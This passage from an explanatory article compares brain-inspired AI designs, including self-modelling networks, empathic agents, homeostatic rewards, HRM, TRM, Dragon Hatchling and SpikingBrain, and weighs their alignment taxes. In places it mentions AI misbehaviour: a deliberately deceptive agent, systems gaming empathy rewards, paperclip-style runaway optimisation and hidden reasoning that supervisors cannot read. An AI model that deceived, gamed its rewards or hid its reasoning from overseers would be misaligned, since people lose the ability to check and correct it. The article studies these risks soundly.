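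Self-modelling made networks simpler in all three tasks that the researchers tried, which were recognising handwritten digits, classifying the pictures in CIFAR-10, and sorting film reviews into positive and negative. It narrowed the spread of the weights in the final layer, so more of them were close to zero. It also lowered the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters a network's solution effectively uses. The researchers removed the extra outputs used for self-modelling before measuring, so the networks they compared had the same shape.

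Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on the film reviews. The smallest networks trained on digits failed to learn their main task when self-modelling had too much weight. It is unclear whether simplicity counts as a safety gain, but if it does, the alignment tax was close to zero at sensible settings.

Self-modelling might improve safety by making systems simpler, because observers need a model of a system to anticipate it, and a simpler system needs a simpler model. Premakumar and colleagues give the example of lions hunting in a group, where each has to predict what the others will do. People who supervise AI systems might also find simpler systems easier to predict. But the study did not test whether an outside observer found the self-modelling networks easier to predict, and a predictable system can still be harmful.

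The study also omitted an obvious comparison with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that makes networks simpler without any self-model. The digit network may not have needed much of a self-model for the extra task. Its final layer received the same hidden activity that it had to predict, so it could have just copied its input.

Modelling one's own body has a clearer practical use. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared robots that learned a model of their own movements with robots that learned their tasks directly. The more independent ways a robot could move, the more it gained from the self-model (R² = 0.90). This is encouraging evidence that self-modelling can become more valuable as systems become more complex, but it covers only capability, not safety.

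### Modelling attention

Attention gives some information more influence over behaviour than the rest. In Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, much as it controls the arm using a model of the body. An agent without such a schema should still be able to pay attention, but should control it less well. People also seem to use the same brain mechanisms to judge what others are attending to, so an agent with a schema should be better at anticipating others.

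*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested this on teams of simulated agents. Each agent saw part of a grid, and an attention mechanism like those in language models weighted the patches of its view. One design had attention alone. Three others added a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, before, after or alongside the attention mechanism. In the fifth design, the attention schema, the recurrent network learned to predict the result of attention and could switch off individual attention weights.

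In one task, the team lost one point at every step, plus one more for each ghost in view. In the other, two agents cleaned a maze together. The schema design earned the most reward in both. Versions without the switch, or with one that acted on movement instead, did worse, so control over attention seems to have mattered. However, Liu and colleagues call the advantage over the other four designs "marginal" and their results preliminary. They did not measure any safety property. A better score in the ghost task also doesn't establish better cooperation, because each agent can help the team just by keeping ghosts out of its own view.

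Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, directly tested whether one network could judge another's attention, in work that AE Studio also helped to fund. The researchers recorded the attention of one network, the sender, as it sorted pictures (golf balls from garbage trucks, for example), then made a shuffled copy of each record. A second network, the receiver, had to tell real records from shuffled ones, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The receiver had already learned to sort pictures, and only its final layers could change as it learned to judge attention.

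| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the sender raised accuracy by 18 to 26 points, compared with only 2 to 10 for one in the receiver. A schema therefore mainly made a network easier to read, as Premakumar and colleagues had suggested it might.

The result may have a less interesting explanation. The schema switches some attention weights off, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the weights after that step. A record with a regular pattern of zeros may be easier to tell from a shuffled one whether or not the network models itself. A control network with the same switch, but no training to predict its own attention, would show whether this explanation is right.

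The schema made no significant difference to how accurately networks sorted pictures, or to how well they learned to sort new ones. It did help with a cooperative game in which two networks coloured a picture over many turns, each without seeing the other's current choice. They shared the reward

$$R = \frac{0.5\, n_{\text{new}}}{1 + 1.7\, n_{\text{overlap}}}$$

Colouring 20 new pixels earns 10 points if the two networks choose different pixels, but only 3.7 if they both choose the same pixel once. Pairs averaged 2.04 points when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when only one did, and 1.76 when neither did. Compared with no schema, the alignment tax was −16% for two schemas and −9% for one. This is the clearest negative tax in these small systems, provided we count predictability as a safety gain and ignore the schema's extra compute.

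In the mixed pairs, the ordinary network coloured more and more pixels as training continued, while its partner with the schema did less of the colouring. Farrell and colleagues infer that the ordinary network had learned to predict its partner, but not the other way round. Being predictable did no harm in a game with a shared reward, but they point out that it is probably a disadvantage in a competition. A company would not want its negotiating agent to reveal its next offer to a rival. Competitive pressure, which AE Studio hopes will encourage the use of other safety methods, might therefore discourage the use of attention schemas.

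### Putting oneself in another's place

A predictable agent may still have no reason to treat others well. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried to supply one. They began with a deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns to estimate the total reward an agent can expect after each possible action. In their empathic version, the agent also imagines that it has swapped places with another agent, and estimates how much reward it could expect there. It then learns to maximise a weighted average of the two:

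$$Q_{\text{empathic}} = \beta\, Q_{\text{self}} + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{swapped}}$$

The setting β controls how selfish the agent is. Suppose a cleaning robot expects 10 points from pushing past a cat and 9 from going round it. In the cat's place, it would expect 0 after the push and 8 after the detour. With β at 1, the robot pushes past. With β at 0.5, the push is worth 5 and the detour 8.5, so it goes round.

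The test used a grid that a robot shared with a randomly moving cat. Either could harm the other in a collision, depending on their positions, and the robot earned a point for every step it survived, up to 500. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. But they also survived for fewer steps on average and learned more slowly, because the cat was the only danger and a robot that eliminated it was safe. They eventually learned to survive without harming the cat, so some of the alignment tax applied only while they were learning.

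Bussmann and colleagues also trained an ordinary DQN with a 100-point penalty for harming the cat, and this reduced harm too. The empathic robot's advantage is that nobody had to think of the harm in advance, because the robot could learn from its own injuries what would be bad for the cat.

In a second grid, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. Each earned 1 point for their first battery, 0.9 for their second, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 points. If it took five and left four for the human, it would earn 4.0 and the human 3.4. Sharing would be a tax of 26% on the robot's own score but −37% on the combined score, which would rise from 5.4 to 7.4. Whether sharing counts as a loss of capability depends on which score the developer measures. In the experiment, less selfish robots collected fewer batteries, and the division was most equal when β was 0.5.

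The method assumes that others want what the agent wants. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. They also wrote the place-swapping step by hand, and the robot needed to know what was around the cat even when the cat was out of view. *EMOTE* (2023) describes a method that instead infers the other agent's rewards from its behaviour. In one of its test worlds, the other agent needs a door open, and the learning agent incurs a small penalty for opening it.

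### Rescuing a child from a vat

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone further in copying the brain. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, modelled emotional empathy with spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, connected a similar model to decisions:

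1. The agent experiences distress and shows it outwardly. Connections strengthen between the neurons for the feeling and those for its outward signs.
2. When the agent sees the same signs in another agent, those connections activate its own distress neurons.
3. The distress neurons suppress simulated dopamine neurons, which supply the learning signal. The agent therefore learns to relieve the other's distress.

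The researchers could turn the agent's empathy up or down. Agents with more empathy were more willing to interrupt their own tasks to help, so the setting changed how they traded off their own goals against others' welfare. They put others first partly because Zhao and colleagues built a rule from moral philosophy into the reward, so the simulated brain circuit doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

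The group's next experiment separated the parts of an agent's motivation more clearly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases it on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent crosses a small grid, earning 1 point for reaching its goal and losing 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats in its way, and some of them contain a trapped person. The task itself gives no reward for rescuing people or protecting vats.

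The agent doesn't know what the trapped person wants, so it uses a set of randomly generated goals. For each one it learns, from its own experience, how much reward it could expect from any position. It can fall into a vat itself, and so it learns that being trapped makes most goals harder to reach. The empathy reward for an action a is the average improvement in the other person's prospects, compared with doing nothing:

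$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Q_i(s_{\text{other}}, a) - Q_i(s_{\text{other}}, \text{nothing})\right]$$

A second term penalises actions that reduce the agent's own prospects across the random goals, which discourages needless damage. Tong and colleagues removed each term in turn. The table shows the results for two of their six grids, one with an empty vat on the shortest route and one where a rescue required a detour.

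| Reward | Empty vats left intact | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 3.8% | 0% |
| Goal and damage penalty | 99.5% | 0% |
| Goal and empathy | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99.2% | 99.8% |

This is a good ablation because each term fixes one problem and neither fixes both. The researchers needed several grids because an agent without empathy could still rescue the trapped person in some layouts. When the person's vat stood on the shortest route, that agent rescued them 98.7% of the time by smashing its way through. Bussmann and colleagues' empathic agent had a similar weakness in these grids, rescuing people near its own route but doing poorly when it had to go out of its way.

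The complete agent still reached its goal in every grid, but by longer routes. If a detour turned a six-step route into a ten-step one, the score would fall from 0.94 to 0.90, an alignment tax of about 4%.

It is less clear how much neuroscience contributed to this success. The random goals come from an earlier AI safety method for avoiding side effects, and the method performed well with both ordinary and spiking networks. The researchers drew on human psychology for the step of applying those goals to someone else's position. They acknowledge that their grids are too simple and that the agent has no understanding of morality.

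Other agents can also exploit altruistic ones. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that give gifts to others but adjust their generosity to the relationship, so that they can cooperate without encouraging exploitation. An agent that helped everyone equally might have a low alignment tax among cooperative partners but a very high one among exploitative ones.

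### Rewards that say when to stop

An agent can also do harm by pursuing a reasonable goal too far. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips keeps making them until it has used up everything people need. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares this to King Midas and points out that people also chase a proxy, such as money, once it becomes their main objective.

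Animals have needs that they can satisfy. Homeostasis keeps quantities such as body temperature and water within a healthy range, and too much can be as dangerous as too little. An AI system could have rewards of the same shape. Suppose an office needs 100 boxes of paperclips, and its AI agent can make up to 1,000. The developer could pay one point per box, or use a reward that peaks at a set point:

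$$r(x) = 100 - \frac{(x-100)^2}{100}$$

| Boxes made | One point per box | Reward with a set point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −8,000 |

If the agent earns one point per box, it makes all 1,000. With the set point, it stops at 100 because the next box would lower its reward. The office loses nothing as long as 100 is the right number. If the office later needs 150 and nobody updates the reward, the agent still makes 100, and the tax on useful boxes is (150 − 100)/150, or 33%. If the agent were making vaccine doses and each of the 1,000 would protect someone, the tax would be 90%.

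*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) distinguishes needs, which have a set point, from goals such as profit, where more is better but each addition matters less. Suppose an agent can collect 100 coins, and its reward is the square root of the number of gold coins plus the square root of the number of silver coins. It earns 10 from 100 gold coins but 14.1 from 50 of each, so it has a reason to balance the two.

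However, diminishing returns don't give the agent a fixed stopping point. If it collects only gold and the effort of collecting each coin subtracts 0.05 from its reward, its best choice is to stop at 100 coins. A more capable agent that needed half the effort per coin would stop at 400. The limit rises with capability, which is a serious weakness in a safety method. A set point doesn't have this problem, but it limits only how much the agent makes. The agent could still use enormous resources to check that it had made exactly 100 boxes, unless the reward also included a penalty for effort.

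Pihlakas built eight main environments to test whether agents can handle such rewards. In one, an agent has to eat and drink enough, but not too much, while collecting gold and silver. Extra food can't make up for thirst. Others contain food that stops growing back if agents eat it too quickly, or reward an agent for letting another one share. The environments record safety and performance separately, including penalties for hunger, excess and injury.

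Much like AE Studio, Pihlakas claims that an agent that fails at this balance is "both biologically unsafe, as well as economically unprofitable". That is plausible for a business, which can't succeed by maximising output while neglecting its staff and customers. But an experiment in these environments could not confirm the claim, because the scoring already rewards balance.

*Hormesis* is the related idea that something can be beneficial in small doses and harmful in large ones. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (2024) applies it to how often an AI system repeats a behaviour. It proposes estimating the amount at which the benefit peaks and the limit beyond which the behaviour does harm. In the paperclip example, these would be 100 and 200 boxes. The preprint includes simulations and presents the approach as a way to prevent a paperclip maximiser. The approach can do this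 only if someone estimates the peak and the limit correctly, including for behaviours no one has seen an AI system try.

### From toy worlds to large models

Experiments this small can show that a mechanism works in principle and which part makes it work. They can also disprove sweeping claims. Bussmann and colleagues' least selfish robots survived for less time, so considerate agents are not always more effective. But we can infer almost nothing about the size of an alignment tax in a large model from its size in a grid, because the researchers chose how dangerous to make the cat and how much to penalise each step.

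Researchers also gave these small systems much of what a large model would have to learn. The vat agent saw the whole grid, including the other person's position, whereas a language model advising someone has to work out from the conversation who might be affected and what would help them.

The agents were also too limited to exploit their rewards in the ways that worry Steven Byrnes. The vat agent's empathy reward depends on its own estimate of another person's prospects. The agent had only six possible actions, and smashing the vat was almost the only way to raise that estimate. A more capable system might find a way to raise it without helping anyone.

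Some of this research has begun to include larger models. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests language models on simple text versions of the balancing tasks. It reports systematic failures that resemble runaway optimisation, even though people often assume that these models are safer than RL agents because they predict text instead of maximising a reward. The study tests whether existing models have the balance that homeostasis would provide, but not whether training them with homeostatic rewards would help.

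Better tests for teams of agents would also help, because most existing ones could not detect a negative tax. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews nine multi-agent safety benchmarks. All nine use restricted, artificial environments, six measure only safety, and just two combine safety and usefulness in their scores.

Self-modelling is probably the easiest of these mechanisms to try in a large model, because it requires only some extra outputs and another term in the loss. Researchers could train one copy of a language model to model itself and another with enough weight decay to make it equally simple. They could then test whether a separate monitoring system predicts dishonest answers more accurately in the self-modelling copy, and whether that copy still performs as well on other tasks.

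## Brain-inspired architectures compared with ordinary networks

Some researchers have redesigned the whole network instead of adding a brain-inspired component to an existing one. These designs compete mainly with the transformer, which passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and underlies most large language models. A brain-inspired design that can't match the transformer's performance has a large alignment tax, and few developers will use it however safely it behaves.

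### A slow module and a fast one

Higher areas of the cortex combine information over long periods, while lower areas deal quickly with details. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, imitated this with a network of two small modules, which they call HRM. The fast module updates its state at every step, and the slow one updates only once every T steps:

$$z_L^{i} = f_L\left(z_L^{i-1}, z_H^{i-1}, x\right)$$

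$$z_H^{i} = f_H\left(z_H^{i-1}, z_L^{i}\right) \text{ if } i \text{ is a multiple of } T, \text{ otherwise } z_H^{i-1}$$

Here x is the puzzle, z_L and z_H are the states of the fast and slow modules, and f_L and f_H are the networks that update them. The fast module works on one part of the problem until its state settles. The slow module then updates its state, which gives the fast one something new to work on.

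In the experiments, each pass had four fast updates and two slow ones. The network then produced an answer and started another pass from where it had stopped, for up to 16 passes in total. Each module has four layers, so 16 passes amount to 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers of computation, from a network with only 27 million parameters. Training corrects the answer after every pass, which the researchers call deep supervision.

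The main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% after training on about 1,000 puzzles, with no earlier training on text. A transformer of the same size trained on the same data scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5%.

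The abstract also claims nearly perfect results on hard Sudoku from 1,000 training examples, but HRM solved 55% of the puzzles with that many. The researchers got the nearly perfect results by training it on 3.8 million puzzles.

Wang and colleagues then looked for a resemblance to real brains. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a network's activity uses:

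$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. The ratio is 4 if activity varies equally along four directions, but about 1.06 if 97% of the variation lies along one of them and 1% along each of the others. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 in HRM's slow module and 30 in its fast one, whereas it was about 41 in both modules of an untrained copy. The ratio is also greater in higher areas of the mouse cortex than in lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25, compared with 2.98 between HRM's modules. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the resemblance helps HRM solve puzzles.

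### What happened when ARC Prize replaced the hierarchy

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, checked both HRM's score and the explanation for it. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives a score of 32% on 100 puzzles that are not available online. That is lower than HRM's score on the public puzzles, but too high for a network that had merely overfitted to them. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize doesn't consider meaningful progress.

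The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time, using the public puzzles.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with a transformer of the same size, and keep everything else | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train with up to 16 passes, but answer after one | More than 15 points higher than training with one |
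| Leave out the 560 training puzzles that are not part of the test | 41% → 31% |
| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

The first row is the matched baseline that the original comparison lacked. Wang and colleagues compared HRM with a transformer that had no hierarchy and went through the puzzle only once. When ARC Prize gave a transformer the same repeated passes as HRM, most of HRM's advantage disappeared, even without tuning the transformer for the task. With a single pass, the two did equally well. HRM also uses more compute than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

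So the hierarchy contributed little on these puzzles, but whether brain inspiration contributed little depends on whether the repeated passes count as brain-inspired. Wang and colleagues present them that way too, comparing the passes with feedback loops in the cortex, and deep supervision with brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs. But the Universal Transformer already had a refinement loop and a learned rule for when to stop, so a developer could have found the useful part without reading any neuroscience.

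ARC Prize also found that HRM is much less general than a language model. HRM trains on a test puzzle's examples beforehand and learns to associate the rule with an identification code. It isn't given the examples when it answers, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training. This isn't cheating, because the test answers stay hidden, but HRM's 40% and o3-mini-high's 34.5% measure rather different abilities, since o3-mini-high needed no training on the particular puzzles.

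### A smaller network without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed the hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network that keeps a current answer, y, and a set of working notes, z. In each round it revises the notes six times and then uses them to revise the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau's reason for having two states is simply that the network needs to store both its latest answer and how it reached that answer.

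The table gives accuracy in percent. TRM has two versions because attention helps with large grids but not with small ones like Sudoku.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
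| TRM without attention | 5–19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

TRM beat HRM on all four tests with about a quarter of the parameters. The TRM paper later won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also put parts of HRM back into TRM and tested them on Sudoku. Using separate networks for the notes and the answer, as HRM does, reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%. Splitting the notes into several levels reduced it to 77.6%.

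The largest loss came from how HRM is trained. To train a network that repeats its steps, developers usually store every intermediate state and work backwards through all of them. Wang and colleagues thought a brain was unlikely to store so much, so HRM adjusts its weights using only the last update of each module. This saves memory, but the shortcut is exact only if the states have stopped changing, and in HRM they generally haven't. When TRM used the shortcut, its accuracy fell to 56.5%. By the alignment tax formula, the shortcut reduced TRM's capability by 35% and separate networks reduced it by about 6%, though neither made the network safer.

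Later work supports the view that repetition matters more than hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses that reached the same conclusion. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five designs over 16 steps. HRM and two transformers that reuse their layers steadily corrected their answers, while a plain transformer and a GRU (an older kind of network) still had more than 30 wrong cells at the end.

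*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that 10.75 points of TRM's score came from solving 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. TRM solved nothing when the puzzle's identification code was replaced with a blank or random one. It also gives only one fixed answer to each question, so it can't yet do the open-ended work people use language models for.

### Reasoning that people can't read

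How HRM and TRM reason is relevant to safety, although both are puzzle solvers that nobody would expect to deceive a user. A language model that writes out a chain of thought gives its supervisors text to read, even if the text omits some of what determined the answer. HRM instead reasons in its hidden states. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage and call chain-of-thought reasoning "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution".

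If hidden reasoning made large models more capable, competitors would have a reason to adopt it, and supervisors would have less of the models' reasoning to read. Competition would then spread less safe designs, contrary to AE Studio's hope that it will spread safer ones.

Interpretability research might make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues converted HRM's intermediate states into grids to watch an answer develop. In mazes, the network seemed to try several paths at once and then drop the blocked ones. In Sudoku, it seemed to follow one line of guesses and go back when it reached a contradiction. They did not establish which algorithm it actually uses.

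These pictures are easy to follow because every intermediate state of a puzzle solver corresponds to a grid, but a half-formed business plan can't be drawn this way. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* also uses more general tools, such as small classifiers that test what information a hidden state contains, and experiments that replace or remove part of a network's activity. Even on ARC-AGI puzzles, the results of these experiments were hard to interpret because each puzzle has a different rule.

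### A language model with readable synapses

The company Pathway built interpretability into the design of its language model. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a network of artificial neurons whose connections change as it reads. The rule comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection gets stronger when one neuron's activity leads to another's. If neuron i has activity Y(i), and neuron j then has activity X(j), the connection σ changes by

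$$\Delta\sigma(i,j) = Y(i)\,X(j)$$

The next time neuron i is active, it passes on its activity multiplied by the connection strength σ(i, j) to neuron j. If a neuron for "British" has an activity of 0.5 and one for "pound" follows with 0.8, the connection between them grows by 0.4. If the "British" neuron later has an activity of 1, that increase adds 0.4 to the signal for "pound". These temporary connections act as the model's memory of the text, much as attention does in a transformer, while the model's ordinary weights stay fixed after training.

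Pathway trained a version of the design that suits ordinary graphics processors and is less like a brain than the description above. Each neuron contributes to a shared message, typically of 256 numbers, that all the others receive, instead of having a separate connection to each of them. A model with 32,768 neurons has about 25 million parameters. The researchers calculated the strength of individual connections after training.

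The capability comparison is fair but limited. Pathway trained its models and GPT-2-type transformers on the same data, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the transformers for the best performance. In a translation task, an extended version of the Dragon Hatchling matched the transformers at every size tested. This suggests an alignment tax close to zero at these sizes, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the result doesn't show that the design could match a current transformer with a thousand times as many parameters.

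There is some evidence on interpretability, but it is narrow. Kosowski and colleagues searched a small translation model for connections that responded to particular ideas, and found one for currencies and one for countries. The currency connection got stronger after both the English "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling". They tested it on 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about other topics in European politics. Of the 2,500 possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence, the connection was stronger for the currency sentence in about 95% (or 93%, based on the correlation they report).

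The researchers didn't run the same search on a matched transformer, and they acknowledge that transformers also have some neurons that respond to a single important idea. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can find interpretable connections in a Dragon Hatchling, but not that it is easier to interpret than a transformer. Knowing where a model represents currencies is also not enough to tell whether it is lying about them.

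Readable parts might also let developers edit a model directly. Kosowski and colleagues tested this by joining two translation models, one trained on French and the other on Portuguese, without further training. The joint model translated into English almost as well as the original models, but when it translated from English, it mixed French, Portuguese and Spanish in the same sentence. A little more training on all the languages fixed this. Safety researchers would want more precision than this to remove a dangerous skill without disturbing others.

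### Whether a design can make behaviour predictable

Pathway's boldest claim is about predictability. A developer might test a model on hour-long tasks and then let it work alone for a week, or test two models separately and then let them exchange messages. In both cases, the developer can predict little from the tests about what will happen.

Kosowski and colleagues compare the model to a gas. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule, because the behaviour of very many similar particles settles into a regular pattern. A Dragon Hatchling also consists of many similar parts, and developers enlarge it mainly by adding more of them. If its behaviour approached a limit as it grew, a developer might be able to use short tests to predict long runs, with a known chance of error. The researchers call this "Axiomatic AI" and suggest that it could reduce the risk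 of a system pursuing a goal in absurd ways, like Bostrom's paperclip maker.

Pathway hopes eventually to derive guarantees about long reasoning, but for now this is a research programme that depends on the limit existing. Even if the limit exists, a theory that applies to every large model of one design can't depend on what a particular model has learned. AE Studio made one blue agent deceptive and kept another honest just by rewarding them differently, and a theory about their architecture alone would have made the same prediction for both.

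Predictability would also have to extend to the situations that matter. A gas behaves regularly when its molecules move more or less independently, but a user who wants to misuse a model chooses inputs deliberately.

Kosowski and colleagues also tried a more brain-like training method, in which corrections no longer travelled back through earlier steps of the text. The model could still produce language but couldn't match ideas between languages. Its prediction error on English translations rose to between 0.75 and 1.05, higher than the error of about 0.65 for a properly trained model that ignores the original sentence. As with HRM's shortcut, a training method that seems more plausible for a brain made the network less capable.

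### Spikes at the scale of language models

The largest brain-inspired language models come from the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) introduced two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. A successor with 5 billion parameters followed in April 2026.

Spiking models copy how a neuron adds up its input until the total reaches a threshold, then sends a pulse called a spike and starts again. If the threshold is 1 and each input adds 0.4, the neuron fires on the third input. Between spikes it sends nothing, so a chip that works the same way could save energy by computing only when a spike arrives.

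Realistic spiking neurons are hard to train in large networks, so *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses simplified ones. It first computes each neuron's activity as an ordinary whole number, then converts that number into a sequence of spikes. The model also handles long texts differently. In full attention, each word draws on every earlier word, so a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. In SpikingBrain2.0, a quarter of the attention layers use only the most relevant blocks of earlier text. The others compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size and update only part of it at each step.

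Pan and colleagues built this model by converting Qwen3-4B, an existing transformer, and training the result to imitate the original. The table uses the alignment-tax formula to calculate the performance lost in the conversion, although nobody has shown that the new model is safer. The last two rows are for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain2.0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
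| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.09 | 68.99 | +5.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.22 | 81.20 | +4.7% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 62.11 | 65.88 | −6.1% |
| RULER (long texts) | 62.28 | 50.87 | +18.3% |
| Average of eight tests | 69.58 | 66.31 | +4.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.96 | 68.76 | +15.1% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 72.28 | 52.32 | +27.6% |

Some of this loss comes from the extra training data rather than the architecture. When Pan and colleagues trained the original Qwen3 on some of the same data, its MMLU score fell from 72.45 to 71.83. The converted model scored 69.86 after the first stage of training, which is 3.6% below the original Qwen3 and 2.7% below the retrained one. The retrained Qwen3 is the closer match, although the converted model had trained on twice as many samples. The researchers attribute most of the gap on instructions and mathematics to having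 less and poorer training data than Qwen3's developers.

These figures also leave out the compute each model uses to answer, where SpikingBrain2.0 does best. With a text of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words), it starts answering ten times as fast as the original. On the same budget, a developer could run it more often or use a larger version, which might turn a positive tax into a negative one. But the speed helps most with long texts, and the model lost 18% on the long-text test.

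The speed also comes from the more efficient attention, not the spikes. This attention runs on ordinary processors, and other developers have adopted similar conversions without citing the brain. The spikes matter on specialized chips. In simulations, spiking computation used 46.5% less power than ordinary whole-number arithmetic at the higher of two clock speeds. Accuracy fell by only 0.69%.

Pan and colleagues claim that their model is efficient, but they don't claim that it is safe. Converting a transformer could even make it less safe. They found that during conversion the model became much worse than the original at following instructions, and that it needed further training to recover. Models also learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, so conversion might damage that ability in the same way. A developer who converted a safe model would need to repeat its safety tests.

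### The bitter lesson

A general argument against expecting much from any of these designs is that simple, general methods with enormous data and compute have repeatedly beaten systems with carefully designed structure, whether or not the structure came from the brain. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called this the "bitter lesson" in 2019. According to Asterisk's essay on Byrnes, AI researchers often took ideas from neuroscience in the early 2010s, but many had accepted Sutton's lesson by around 2020. Transformers, which owe little to neuroscience, kept improving as they grew.

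The objection matters for alignment taxes because an advantage at one size can become a disadvantage at another. Suppose a safe, brain-inspired design scores 50 on some test and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while a transformer scores 45 but gains 10. At the starting size, the safe design has a tax of −11%. The two are equal with ten times the compute, but with a hundred times, the safe design has a tax of about 8%, and no competitor would be forced to adopt it.

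ARC-AGI scores fit this pattern to some extent. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, the large language model Grok 4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1, well above TRM's 44.6%. A system that others built around Grok 4 reached 79.6%. ARC Prize rightly emphasises that networks like TRM are small for what they achieve, but enlarging TRM made it worse. Its Sudoku accuracy fell to 79.5% with four layers instead of two, probably because 1,000 training puzzles were too few for a larger network. Built-in structure is most useful when data are scarce, and developers of large language models have plenty of data.

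Defenders of brain-inspired AI reply that several ideas from the brain did scale. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image, drew on studies of the visual cortex. DeepMind's 2013 system for learning Atari games stored its experiences and trained on them again, much as the hippocampus replays memories. It also used temporal-difference learning, in which an agent learns from the change between one prediction of reward and the next. Some dopamine neurons respond in a very similar way.

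The last example is weaker than it looks, because Sutton himself helped develop temporal-difference learning, drawing on psychologists' studies of animals, before neuroscientists recognised the pattern in dopamine neurons. The dopamine finding gave researchers more confidence in a method they already had. The list also contains only successes, and we would need to count the failures too to judge how often the brain is a good guide. SpikingBrain's developers had to drop most of what makes a spiking neuron realistic before they could train a large model.

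Still, the reply and the objection are compatible. Convolution, replay, temporal-difference learning and repeated passes are all simple ideas that can use more compute, which is what Sutton recommends. Wang and colleagues trained a plain transformer of HRM's size on all 3.8 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved only 16.9% of them, while HRM solved nearly all. More data didn't make up for the missing passes. The parts that added little or did harm, such as the two-level hierarchy and the training shortcut, were closer copies of the brain.

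Commercial and government interest will probably keep this research going whether or not it helps with safety. HRM comes from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, and the Dragon Hatchling comes from Pathway, in Palo Alto. Several Chinese state science programmes and a company that makes brain-inspired chips helped fund SpikingBrain. Most of these developers want better reasoning or cheaper computing, and only Pathway makes predictability a central aim.

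The Asterisk essay recommends taking training signals from the brain rather than architectures, which would avoid much of the tax described here. If Byrnes or anyone else worked out a reward that made an agent care about people, a developer might be able to use it with a transformer instead of switching to a more brain-like but less capable network.

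## Whether larger models become more or less like brains

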